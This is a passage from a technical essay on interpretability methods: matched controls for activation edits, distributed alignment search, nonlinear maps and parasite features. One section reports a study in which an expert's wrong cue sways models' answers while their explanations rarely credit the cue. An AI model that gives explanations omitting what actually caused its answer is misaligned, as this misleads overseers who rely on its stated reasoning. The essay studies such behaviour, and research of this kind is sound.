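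More basically, the study had no specific target wager for each prompt. Human behaviour can't supply one, because the language models in the study's larger behavioural test often departed from it, for instance by betting more after settled losses. The matched prompts could have supplied one. A researcher could record Gemma's wagers on the open and settled versions and keep the pairs where they differ. Copying the layer-18 activation from the settled run into the open one, first whole and then only along the recovered direction, would test whether Gemma then makes the same wager as in the settled version. If copying the whole activation produced that wager and copying the direction alone didn't, the experiment would show that the activation affects the wager but that the probe had found the wrong part of it.

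## Building controls that match the intervention

Walsh and Barkett's edits raised Gemma's average wager slightly whether they pushed the model towards "settled" or towards "open". This is unsurprising, because almost any sizeable change to an activation affects the output. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), researchers added an anger vector to GPT-2-XL's activations and compared its effect with that of a random vector of the same length. The random vector changed the model's next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, but the generated text looked much the same as before. A random vector ten times as long changed the text noticeably.

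An effect is therefore evidence about a variable only to the extent that it exceeds the effect of a matched control, which carries no information about that variable. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, a single-author preprint, writes this as

specificity = Δ(tested intervention) − Δ(control),

where Δ is the change in whatever the researcher measures. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gives a simple case. The researchers took 42 yes/no questions about cause and effect that the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered wrongly, and overwrote one activation with its counterpart from a matched question. This corrected 57.1% of the answers. But a random activation of the same shape corrected 31.0%, apparently because scrambling that layer inclines the model towards "Yes". The specificity is 26.1 percentage points. It is worth reporting the control's share of the effect as well,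 here 31.0/57.1 or 54%, because with enough data even a tiny excess becomes statistically significant.

The control determines how much the excess means. The table lists controls roughly from weakest to strongest, but matched components apply only to tests of whole components, and neutral donors apply only to transplants between runs.

| Control | Explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves open |
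|---|---|---|
| No edit | The model would have given this output anyway. | Any change to the activation would do the same. |
| Random direction, equal length | Any push of this size would do the same. | The network hardly responds to most random directions. |
| Random direction, matched to the activations' covariance | Any push along the directions in which activations usually vary would do the same. | The fitting procedure tends to find influential directions, whatever the labels. |
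| Components matched on layer, kind and general importance | These components matter for all text. | They carry something else that this task needs. |
| Neutral donor input | Any transplanted activation would do the same. | The donors differ in more than the variable. |
| Same pipeline, scrambled labels | The pipeline would find an equally effective direction without the variable. | The edits differ in size, or a correlated variable causes the effect. |

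### Random directions

If an edit adds c·d to an activation, where d is a unit vector, the simplest control adds c·r, where r is a random unit vector. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses this control for edits meant to change the language a model writes in. The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so the cosine between r and d is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02. The control therefore changes the activation by the same amount as the tested edit, but barely moves it along d.

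Two edits of equal length can disrupt a network by different amounts, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 10 along one and 1 along each of the rest. A uniformly random direction has, on average, 1% of its squared length along the first dimension. A vector drawn from a normal distribution with the activations' own covariance has about half of its expected squared length there. Rescaling that vector to length one gives a covariance-matched control. Later layers probably respond more to such a vector, since they were trained on activations that vary in this way.

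The choice of random directions can change a conclusion. Earlier work had found that replacing a GPT-2 activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed the output much more than moving the activation an equal distance in a random direction, so the reconstruction errors seemed unusually harmful. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with covariance-matched directions, and most of the gap disappeared, though the size of the reduction depended on the layer.

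Lee and Heimersheim also found a mistake that makes a control too strong. An earlier baseline pushed each activation towards a randomly generated one, along x_random − x_original. This partly subtracts the original activation, which is disruptive in itself. When they used the difference between two randomly generated activations instead, the effect was smaller.

Another option is to match the edits in units of natural variation. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used both kinds of control when steering models' judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a text. One set used steps of equal length, and the other used steps of two standard deviations along each control's own direction. Laubrock then ranked the tested direction's effect among those of the controls.

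### An expert's opinion as a known cause

Eftekharizadeh used stricter controls to study how language models explain their answers. A model's explanation may depend on whatever caused the answer, or the model may make up a plausible story from the answer alone. To give the answers a known cause, Eftekharizadeh took 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult test questions, and began each with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong.

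This cue raised the rate at which models chose the named option by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B. The models chose that option about 22% of the time without the cue, so omitting the uncued comparison would have overstated the effect by about 22 points. Yet the models credited the expert in only 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of their explanations, respectively. A model might still use the cue when it writes an explanation that doesn't mention it, so testing this requires interventions.

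In each test, the prompt contained the cued question, the answer X that the cue had named, and the words "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The answer stayed the same throughout, so an edit could affect only the explanation. For comparison, a second prompt had the expert choose a different wrong option, X′. Eftekharizadeh measured how far an edit moved the probabilities of the explanation's first token towards those under the second prompt:

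Δ = (p* − p)·u / (p′ − p)·u.

Here p is the probability in the unedited run, p* the probability in the edited run, and p′ the probability in the run with the other cue, and u is log p′ − log p. An edit with no effect scores 0, and an edit that has as large an effect as changing the cue scores 1.

The first test looked for components of Qwen3-1.7B that carry the cue's effect on the explanation. The top 24 of 476 components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as random components of the same kind from the same layers. In a separate set of questions, however, the ratio was 1.85 and the effect was 0.57 times its standard deviation, both below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set for each. The method had found a large effect in earlier work with a different cue, where the top 24 components recovered 91% of the effect on the model's answers, 2.85 times the matched baseline. But that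 ratio fell to 1.28 when the score covered the whole output instead of one position, and a single random component then reproduced 104% of the effect.

These controls were less strict than the preprint's own standard, which also calls for matching on general importance. Some components help a model write any fluent text, so ablating them will disturb an explanation whether or not they carry the cue. Researchers could match on importance by measuring how much ablating each component raises the model's error on unrelated text, then choosing controls with similar scores.

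### Splitting a transplant effect

Eftekharizadeh next copied component activations from the run in which Qwen3-1.7B answered a question (the "donor" run) into the run in which it explained the answer. When the donor's cue named X, copying the activations had an effect of 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of changing the cue. On its own, this result looks like good evidence that the copied activations carried the cue into the explanation.

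With a second donor, whose cue named X′, the researcher can split the effect into a generic part G, which both donors produce, and a part C, which depends on the cue that the donor carried:

G = (Δ_X + Δ_X′)/2 and C = (Δ_X′ − Δ_X)/2.

If the donor with X scores 0.05 and the donor with X′ scores 0.25, then G is 0.15 and C is 0.10. Any donor would move the explanation by about 0.15, and the identity of the cue adds or subtracts 0.10. In the experiment, the donor with X′ scored 0.189, so G was 0.1915 and C was −0.0025, which means that nearly the whole effect was generic.

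The cause was misalignment, as copying by position had put activations from the cue's words onto other words in the question. Eftekharizadeh corrected this by using a neutral sentence with the same number of tokens, in which the expert "did not conclude what the answer is". Deleting the cue would have shortened the prompt and shifted every later position. After the correction, G was −0.005 and C was −0.0009, and both 95% confidence intervals included zero. The interval for C was still consistent with a specific effect of up to about 2% of the effect of a real change of cue.

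A neutral donor has to be neutral in content as well as length. Eftekharizadeh also tried a sham cue in which the expert chose an option that did not exist. Its generic effect was −0.053, ten times as large as the neutral sentence's, and its specific effect was only 0.001. If the study had used that donor and reported only the total effect, the model's reaction to an odd sentence could have been mistaken for transport of the cue.

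### Scrambling the labels

The last and most precise test started from a recovered direction. For each question, Eftekharizadeh took the activation at the last token of the question prompt under the cue for X′ and subtracted the activation under the cue for X. A least-squares fit then assigned each option a vector β so that β_X′ − β_X best matched these differences. For each question left out of the fit, the direction was β_X′ − β_X rescaled to length one. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fit accounted for 95% of the squared length of the differences on these questions (R² = 0.95).

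To test whether the explanation depended on this direction, Eftekharizadeh erased it from the activation and compared the effect with that of erasing two control directions. One was a covariance-matched random direction. The other was fitted by the same procedure, but with the option letters randomly permuted for each training question, so that the differences remained but were no longer paired with the right options. This second control resembles a control task for a probe, except that the researcher compares effects on the output instead of accuracies.

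The table gives each effect in Llama-3.2-3B as a percentage of the effect of changing the cue itself. The seed affects only the controls. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Direction erased | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Covariance-matched | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Scrambled labels | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Cue minus covariance-matched | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
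| Cue minus scrambled | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The cue direction had a larger effect than the covariance-matched control in all three seeds, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The scrambled directions reproduced 61% to 76% of that difference, and the remainder was distinguishable from zero in only two seeds. With the covariance-matched control alone, the result would have looked like a small but reliable effect of the cue.

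To count a result as specific, Eftekharizadeh required the control's share of the effect, |Δ(control)|/|Δ(tested)|, to be below 50% even at the upper end of its confidence interval. The scrambled control failed this rule in every seed. The covariance-matched control also failed it in two seeds, because the ratio ignores sign and so counts an effect in the opposite direction against the claim. Eftekharizadeh's statement that a geometry-matched control alone would not have rejected the result is therefore true of the difference but not of the preprint's own rule. A second rule required the control's effect to be at most 10% of the effect of a real change of cue. The control could hardly have failed this rule, since the cue direction's own effect was only 0.28%.

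The scrambled control may also be too strict. Each scrambled direction mixes the same differences between cued activations, and with an R² of 0.95, those differences consist almost entirely of information about which option the cue named. Erasing a mixture that is wrong for the question could still remove some of that information, in which case part of the control's effect would come from the cue. Fitting the same pipeline to a variable that should not matter, such as the expert's job title, would avoid this problem. The scrambling also changed which options occurred together in the training pairs, so Eftekharizadeh calls the comparison a stress test and does not claim that it isolates the cue's identity.

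Methods that train directly on a model's outputs need a control that scrambles those outputs, because they serve as the labels. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of grammatical tasks, replaces the two correct next words with arbitrary ones. Instead of finding a direction that switches "he" to "she", a method must find one that switches "dog" to "give". The benchmark then subtracts the effect on this control task from the effect on the real one. In Pythia-1B, the trained method DAS had an average effect of 10.74 in log odds on the real tasks, compared with 3.66 for a linear probe's direction. After the subtraction, DAS had 3.34 and the probe 4.24, so the ranking reversed. Random directions stayed near zero on both measures, so comparing against them would not have shown the reversal.

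A control task adjusts for the method's general ability to produce an effect, but it doesn't show what the network itself produces at a particular site. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend comparing a learned direction with a swap of the whole activation at the same site, because the whole swap involves no training. They trained a direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B to reverse the model's verdict on film reviews. At the last activation before the output, it moved the answer 2.98 times as far as the whole swap did. They proved that the effects of perpendicular parts of the activation approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the activation must have pulled the answer back by about twice the whole swap's effect. A larger effect than the whole swap's therefore doesn't show that the direction captures the variable better.

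### Auditing the size of the edit

Two directions of length one can produce edits of very different sizes, and which edit is larger can depend on the intervention. If the activation is h = (6, 1), erasing the direction (1, 0) moves it by 6, while erasing (0, 1) moves it by only 1. If the researcher instead replaces a coordinate with its value from a counterfactual run, where the activation is h′ = (6, 4), replacing along (1, 0) changes nothing, while replacing along (0, 1) moves the activation by 3.

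An audit computes these sizes for every input and every control. For a direction v of length one, they are

erasure: m = |h·v|
replacement: m = |(h′ − h)·v|.

The researcher divides the control's edit by the tested edit for each input and reports the median. Eftekharizadeh reported medians across the three seeds.

| Model and edit | Scrambled edit ÷ cue edit | Covariance-matched edit ÷ cue edit |
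|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, erasure | 0.83 to 1.04 | about 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, erasure | 1.5 to 1.7 | 3.3 to 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, erasure | 0.88 to 1.23 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, replacement | 0.36 to 0.39 | 0.08 to 0.09 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled control reproduced most of the cue direction's effect. The edits for the two were about the same size, so a larger disturbance to the activation does not explain the control's effect. In Qwen3-8B, both controls had larger effects than the cue direction under erasure, but their edits were also larger, which makes the cue direction's failure to outperform them harder to interpret.

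The audit matters most for Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added after the other three models and which was the only one to pass. Replacing the activation's component along the cue direction had 0.047% of the effect of actually changing the cue, with a confidence interval from 0.020% to 0.075%. This exceeded both controls in all three seeds. The scrambled directions reproduced 16% to 23% of the effect, well within the 50% limit. Erasing the cue direction had no clear effect.

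But the edit to the cue direction was about three times as large as the scrambled control's and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched control's. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, equal edits would have raised the scrambled control's share to between 42% and 65%, a range that includes the limit. This estimate is rough because it combines median edit sizes with average effects, but it shows that the difference in edit size could explain the pass.

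This kind of imbalance is hard to avoid with replacement because the researcher fits the tested direction to the difference between the two runs, so the runs differ more along it than along a control direction. One remedy is to rescale the control's edit to match the size of the tested edit for each input. The rescaled control no longer inserts a value from a real run, so it is sensible to report both versions. Eftekharizadeh had fixed the analysis in advance and left the results unscaled, but reported both the pass and the imbalance.

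### Reading a pass and a failure

A claim of causal use requires more than passing a matched control. The edits must also be comparable in size, and the inputs must differ only in the variable that the claim names. The second condition failed in all four of Eftekharizadeh's models. The answer under discussion was always X, so changing the cue from X to X′ changed both which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer. Even with edits of equal size, the fourth model's pass could reflect agreement instead of the option's identity. On questions with enough options, a researcher could change only the option named by comparing two cues that both contradict the answer.

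If an intervention fails a control, the experiment has not established that the model uses the representation, but the model may still use it. Eftekharizadeh edited one direction at a single token, in layer 2 or 3, where the cue was easiest to recover. As in other erasure tests, the model could have got the cue from a nonlinear copy or from another position, since the expert's sentence was still in the prompt. The component and transplant tests were also narrow, in different ways.

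A failure can also take several forms, which call for different next steps. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the cue direction had no measurable effect, so the share of the effect that a control reproduced was meaningless. The next step there would be to try a different site or kind of edit. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the component along the cue direction had a statistically significant effect, but it was only about 0.01% of the effect of a real change of cue. More data would make that estimate more precise, but the effect would still be too small to matter. In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect was clear, but most of it appeared without the correct labels, so the priority there is a better control.

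## How a flexible search can manufacture a causal result

DAS adjusts its axes until swaps along them make a network give the outputs that a hypothesis predicts. The learned intervention is therefore itself a fitted model, and it can supply the structure that the researcher hoped to find in the network. A single axis in a 768-dimensional layer already has 768 adjustable numbers. In the CausalGym benchmark, DAS had a large effect even when its task was to switch between two arbitrary words. More flexible searches make the problem worse, and with enough flexibility, even a perfect score gives no information about the network.

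### Matching any network to any algorithm

An alignment map φ is an invertible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers. The researcher applies φ to the base and source activations, copies some of the resulting numbers from the source into the base, and applies φ⁻¹ to get the edited activation. In DAS, φ is a rotation, but the general theory of causal abstraction, which defines when an algorithm describes a network, requires only that φ be invertible.

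Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this requirement is too weak. If φ can be any invertible function, then for any network and any algorithm there is a map under which every interchange intervention gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. One can number the possible inputs one by one, as with all finite texts.
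2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

Language models can easily meet these conditions. The paper shows that the second holds almost surely in a transformer with random weights, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

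An example sketches why such a map exists. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11. By the second assumption, each activation identifies its addition problem. The swap produces a list of numbers that combines part of one problem's code with the rest of the other's, and the map can arrange the codes so that no ordinary run produces this list. The inverse map can then send the list to any activation. By the third assumption, some activation at that layer makes the network answer 81, and a map that sends the list there satisfies the carry hypothesis. If a different hypothesis required 37, a different map could send the same list to an activation that gives 37, because φ is in effect a lookup table from pairs of problems to required answers.

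The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map from limited data. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it does, using the pair-matching task from the original DAS experiments. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stores each comparison. With a flexible nonlinear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible map also achieved an IIA above 80% on a network with random weights.

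Their second task was indirect object identification. A model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Replacing its value should change the answer to the other name. The researchers trained nonlinear maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and IIA was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the computation. In the two smallest models, IIA was lower after full training than before it, although neither model had learned the task.

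A low score from a flexible search is also hard to interpret. On the matching task, the researchers also tested an algorithm that copies the first item and computes the answer from it. IIA stayed near 50% for every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the first item was present in the activations and that even the nonlinear map lacked the capacity to use it.

This leaves researchers with what the paper calls the non-linear representation dilemma. A search limited to linear maps will miss a variable that the network stores in another form, but an unrestricted search can succeed on a network that doesn't have the variable. There is no principled rule for how much flexibility to allow. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, since a powerful probe can memorise labels, and they never agreed on a rule there either.

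### Which maps should count

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that implementing a computation is trivial if any mapping between physical and computational states counts. The usual answer was to require that the mapping also respect causes and counterfactuals. The theorem is a stronger version of the problem because its mappings already meet that requirement.

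One could respond by allowing only "natural" maps, or by requiring independent evidence that a state represents something before calling it a variable. Geiger and colleagues discuss three conditions for representation: the state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. But they also think that a state often gets its content from its causal role, which the alignment map identifies. If so, a loose standard for maps will produce too many representations, and requiring that states be representations can't fix the standard by itself.

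Their own solution is to separate implementation from explanation. They are inclined to accept any invertible map as evidence that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because researchers can use even a contrived map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on untried inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes and faces match in the same way. If the child has learned a general algorithm, we can predict that the child will also succeed with arrows, which we couldn't predict from a lookup table of shapes and faces.

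This reply is testable, and the identification experiments support it. The flexible map generalised well to new sentences with familiar names, but its IIA was low when the training and test sentences had different names. An ordinary held-out set would therefore not have revealed the problem.

In their reply, Geiger and colleagues also argue for linear maps. An algorithm that works through states native to the network is more likely to extend to new inputs, and information in linear form is plausibly easy for later layers to use. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. They knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable in nonlinear form, though researchers had found one in small recurrent networks trained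 to repeat sequences. They expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks.

The training history of Pythia-410M suggests the same conclusion. The model began to learn indirect object identification at around step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored near 100% throughout training, even before the first step, but the linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but said they could not justify the intuition formally. They also noted that the linear map's score sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which means that even a linear map may perform part of the task itself.

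### When a subject's gender controls the verb

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues test whether restricting the search to linear maps solves the problem. They distinguish two kinds of direction in a layer. A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some property from inputs that don't. Pushing the activation far enough either way along a steering direction determines the network's output. A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction with a steering direction, though the network itself does not connect the two.

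Their thought experiment starts with a language model that conjugates verbs correctly. They add one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, with no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. They then consider only that neuron and one direction that controls the verb, where a positive value gives "are" and a negative value gives "is". In these two coordinates, "The man next to the counter" has the activation (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" has (1, −0.5), so the model correctly continues both with "is".

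Copying the first coordinate from the woman to the man gives (1, −0.5), and the verb doesn't change. Copying the second changes nothing, because the two values are equal. But DAS can select the diagonal axis u = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the two activations is (2, 0), so the swap adds u(u · (2, 0)) = (1, 1) and moves the man's activation to (0, 0.5). The model now outputs "are". The subject's gender appears to control the number of the verb, even though the neuron that differs between the two subjects has no effect on anything.

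A rotation can exploit this only to a limited extent. The same axis has to measure the difference between the inputs and determine where the edit goes, so the push along the steering direction is at most half of the gap between the genders. If the verb coordinate were −5, a push of 1 would not be enough. A general invertible linear map can use separate directions:

ã = a_base + (r · (a_source − a_base)) w, with r · w = 1.

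Here r picks out the difference between the inputs, and w sets the direction of the edit. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 4), the swap adds (2, 8) and moves the man from (−1, −5) to (1, 3), well into the plural range.

Sutter and colleagues proved that a linear map of this kind exists whenever the two directions exist, don't coincide, and separate the inputs clearly enough. The last condition limits the multiplier λ in w = (1, λ). Suppose the verb is singular below −1 and plural above 1, and that the gender values of any two women differ by at most 0.1. Then λ must be above 3 to move a man from −5 past 1. To keep the verb the same when one woman replaces another, 0.1λ must be below 4, the distance from −5 to −1, so λ must be below 40. Any λ between 3 and 40 produces perfect results. Sutter and colleagues also proved a similar theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions.

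They then looked for the same effect in real models. The sentences had singular subjects, half masculine and half feminine, and they searched for a map that would make gender control the verb. The map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotated the activation, applied a linear map to two of the new coordinates, and swapped one of them. In Pythia-1B, this produced strong effects across the layers on held-out pairs, while a plain rotation produced weaker and less consistent ones.

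The results from the other two models cast more doubt on the linear restriction. The figures here are from each method's best layer, converted from the paper's logarithmic scale. In Qwen2-1.5B, the rotation multiplied the odds of the predicted verb by about 8, and the more flexible map by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the corresponding figures were about 13 and 12. Ordinary DAS can therefore produce a sizeable effect for a rule that English doesn't have. For comparison, the more flexible map multiplied the odds by about 74 in Pythia-1B when the variable was the subject's real grammatical number.

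Comparing the gender hypothesis with the model's ordinary answers would rule it out, because it predicts that an unedited model will write "The woman next to the counter are". The danger comes from false hypotheses that pass this comparison.

### The apparent carry in Llama

Llama-3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers correctly, so it is reasonable to hypothesize that it uses a carry. Rotations could not isolate one, as the benchmark results showed, but the slightly more flexible map appeared to. At layer 20, swapping a single coordinate between addition problems changed the answers as swapping a carry would, for example from 91 to 81.

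To check this, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map for nine rules that make no arithmetical sense. Each rule still distinguished inputs by their carry, but changing the carry had to shift the answer by a set amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Under the rule for 3, copying the carry value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88. The search reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every rule. Llama doesn't add using a carry worth 3, so the search must have attached the carry to a direction that shifts answers by 3. Because the search also works for these arbitrary amounts, its success with 10 is not evidence that Llama uses a carry worth 10.

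They also deleted the two dimensions the map had found for the real carry hypothesis. Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. In ten trials, deleting random pairs of dimensions at the same layer left it at 99.12%, plus or minus 0.13 points.

If those dimensions held the model's only record of the carry, deleting them should have lowered accuracy by far more than 0.3 points. With random digits, 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits produce a carry, so if the deletion had made the model treat every problem as having no carry, accuracy would have dropped to about 55%. The small loss is strong evidence that ordinary addition doesn't depend on the subspace, even though swaps in it can control the answer.

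The deletion result isn't conclusive, as the researchers acknowledge. Later layers may have compensated for the deletion, as in the experiments by McGrath and colleagues, or there may be a second copy of the carry elsewhere in the model. The loss of 0.3 points is small but more than twice the reported variation among the random trials, so the model may use the subspace slightly. A stricter test would delete the subspace at several consecutive layers and score problems with a carry separately.

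Even if this subspace is a parasite, Llama could still compute a real carry somewhere else, in a form that the map couldn't isolate. The nine absurd rules and the deletion support the narrower conclusion that this search did not find one.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

A search can also mislead even when its result is not spurious, because many different algorithms can align with the same network, as Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

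A pair of circuits from Geiger and colleagues illustrates how this happens. Both circuits take two pairs of items and return true if both pairs match or neither does. The first circuit checks each pair and compares the results. The second checks the first pair, then works out the final answer directly from all four items, without checking the second pair separately. The missing result can still be recovered, because the second pair matches exactly when the final answer agrees with the check on the first pair. Using a map that combines those two values, one will therefore find the first circuit's algorithm inside the second.

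A narrow set of inputs can leave further alternatives undetected. If each item can only be 0 or 1, comparing the first item with the third and the second with the fourth gives the same final answer as the original method on all 16 inputs. With more kinds of item, the two methods can give different answers. For circle, circle, square, star, the original method answers "no" because the first two items match and the last two don't. The regrouped method compares circle with square and circle with star, and answers "yes" because both pairs differ. Using a wider set of inputs is the easiest way to rule out such alternatives before any intervention.

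Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) assumes that each concept occupies its own block of coordinates. It proves that we can rewrite the coordinates within a block in any invertible way and move coordinates to new positions while preserving every causal description based on those blocks, as long as we update the record of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other change breaks at least one such description. Two searches that find the same two-dimensional subspace but choose different axes inside it therefore agree about the variable.

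Mixing blocks is different because it can turn a simple edit into a small computation. Suppose a map replaces two binary coordinates, x₁ and x₂, with y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 when they are equal, and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 writes a constant in the old coordinates, but in the new ones it copies y₂ into y₁, so the result depends on the current state. A sufficiently complex map can hide a great deal of computation in its edits this way.

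Parasites are a separate problem from non-uniqueness, though they add to it. Even if only one map fits a hypothesis, it could still join two unrelated directions. Conversely, two algorithms could both describe a network's real computation at different levels of detail. Choosing between them then requires criteria besides accuracy. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one pair of items. A second algorithm that includes the exception would fit better, but the simpler one may predict more and lets us describe the exception as a mistake.

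### Testing the search itself

A researcher can measure how much of a result comes from the search itself by running the search where it should fail. The table shows what to expect from a map that works as a lookup table and from one that has found a parasite.

| Check | Lookup table | Parasite |
|---|---|---|
| Run the search on an untrained network | Succeeds | May fail, since an untrained network may have no suitable steering direction |
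| Run it on an absurd hypothesis | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Test on names or words absent from training | Fails | Can succeed |
| Plot the effect of moving activations around the learned subspace | Only possible for a low-dimensional map | Inputs and outputs separate along different directions |

The untrained network should have the same architecture as the trained one, and the search should get the same data, map and training time. If the search reaches perfect IIA on the untrained network, as it did in the Pythia experiments, then perfect IIA on the trained model is uninformative. A low score on the untrained network suggests that the map isn't powerful enough to produce the result by itself. It doesn't rule out a parasite, because a trained model has strong directions for controlling verbs or digits that a random one may lack.

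One can also check the search by running it on the trained model itself with an absurd hypothesis. The hypothesis can keep the real input property and change its supposed effect, as with a carry worth 3, or keep the effect and change its supposed cause. Sutter and colleagues took the second approach with sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", whose sentiment Llama had to label positive or negative. They trained a map to make the topic control the answer, with entertainment leading to "positive" and food to "negative". For the carry, one could test whether the tens digit is controlled by whether the first number is even. For the scores to be comparable, the absurd search needs the same number of training pairs as the real one and the same share of pairs whose answer should change. A carry score of 97% would be weak evidence that the model uses the carry if absurd rules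 scored 96.6%.

Next, the researcher repeats the search with maps of increasing complexity, on both the trained and the untrained network, and reports the score at every level. A sensible range runs from single neurons through rotations to nonlinear maps of one, two, four and eight layers. For Pythia-410M, the eight-layer map scored about the same before and after training, whereas the one- and two-layer maps reached perfect scores only as training advanced. The gap between the trained and untrained networks at each level is more informative than the best score. Reporting every level doesn't settle which one is right, but it prevents the researcher from presenting only the level at which the hypothesis succeeded.

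If the map acts on two dimensions, the researcher can also plot what Sutter and colleagues call an intervention landscape. They covered the plane with points, moved the activation of a randomly chosen test input to each point, and recorded how the output changed. For genuine number agreement, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural ones. Swapping a subject of one kind for the other therefore moved the activation to where the other kind normally lies. For gender and for the carry, both groups of inputs lay in a region where the output didn't change. The groups were separated along one diagonal and the outputs along the other, so a successful swap moved the activation somewhere neither group occupied.

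The right angle between those diagonals, which the researchers treat as a sign of parasitism, may be misleading. The linear part of the map stretches the plane, which can change angles, and unrelated directions need not be perpendicular even without stretching. The position of the inputs relative to the output regions is a more reliable sign, because stretching doesn't affect it.

The last check is to test on new inputs, but this doesn't catch every manufactured result. Unfamiliar names revealed the lookup table in indirect object identification. But the absurd map for sentiment worked on topics and adjectives absent from its training data, and made the predicted answer about 37 times as likely relative to the other. It generalised because it depends on a real distinction between food and entertainment, and the words "breakfast" and "concert" fall on the expected sides of the direction that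 separates them.

A more demanding test relies on the fact that a representation must be able to be wrong. If a coordinate holds Llama's carry, then Llama's answer should tend to be wrong by ten on unedited problems where the coordinate takes the wrong value. Because Llama's accuracy is above 99%, the test would need harder additions to produce enough errors. A match would support the hypothesis but not prove it, since a shared cause earlier in the network could make both the coordinate and the answer wrong. If the coordinate were often wrong while the answers stayed right, it would be hard to maintain that Llama gets its carry from that coordinate.

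## Checking that an edit works through the network's normal computation

A parasite feature combines two directions that both vary in ordinary runs. A search can also use a direction along which activations stay constant on ordinary inputs, but where a change would affect the output. Editing along that direction creates an activation that the network never produces itself, and later layers may respond to it by a route they never normally use. Even if the network then gives exactly the answer that a hypothesis predicts, the experiment doesn't show how the network reaches that answer without the edit.

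### A silent direction that passes a swap test

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network that copies a number x from its input to its output. It has three hidden neurons with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first also equals x but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so they call it dormant.

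The base input is 1, with activation (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, with activation (5, 0, 5). A swap that transfers the input should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Direction swapped | Edited activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of h₁ and h₂, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap looks as successful as the genuine one. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and projecting that difference onto the diagonal direction gives an edit of (2, 2, 0). The difference of 4 in the disconnected neuron therefore adds 2 to the dormant neuron, and the network doubles the dormant neuron's value. Copying the full values of both neurons would instead give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

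Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object identification task. They swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. This swap should make the model answer with the wrong name. They used DAS to find one direction in layer 8's MLP, which processes each position separately, and another in the residual stream, which is the running total of the layers' outputs at a position.

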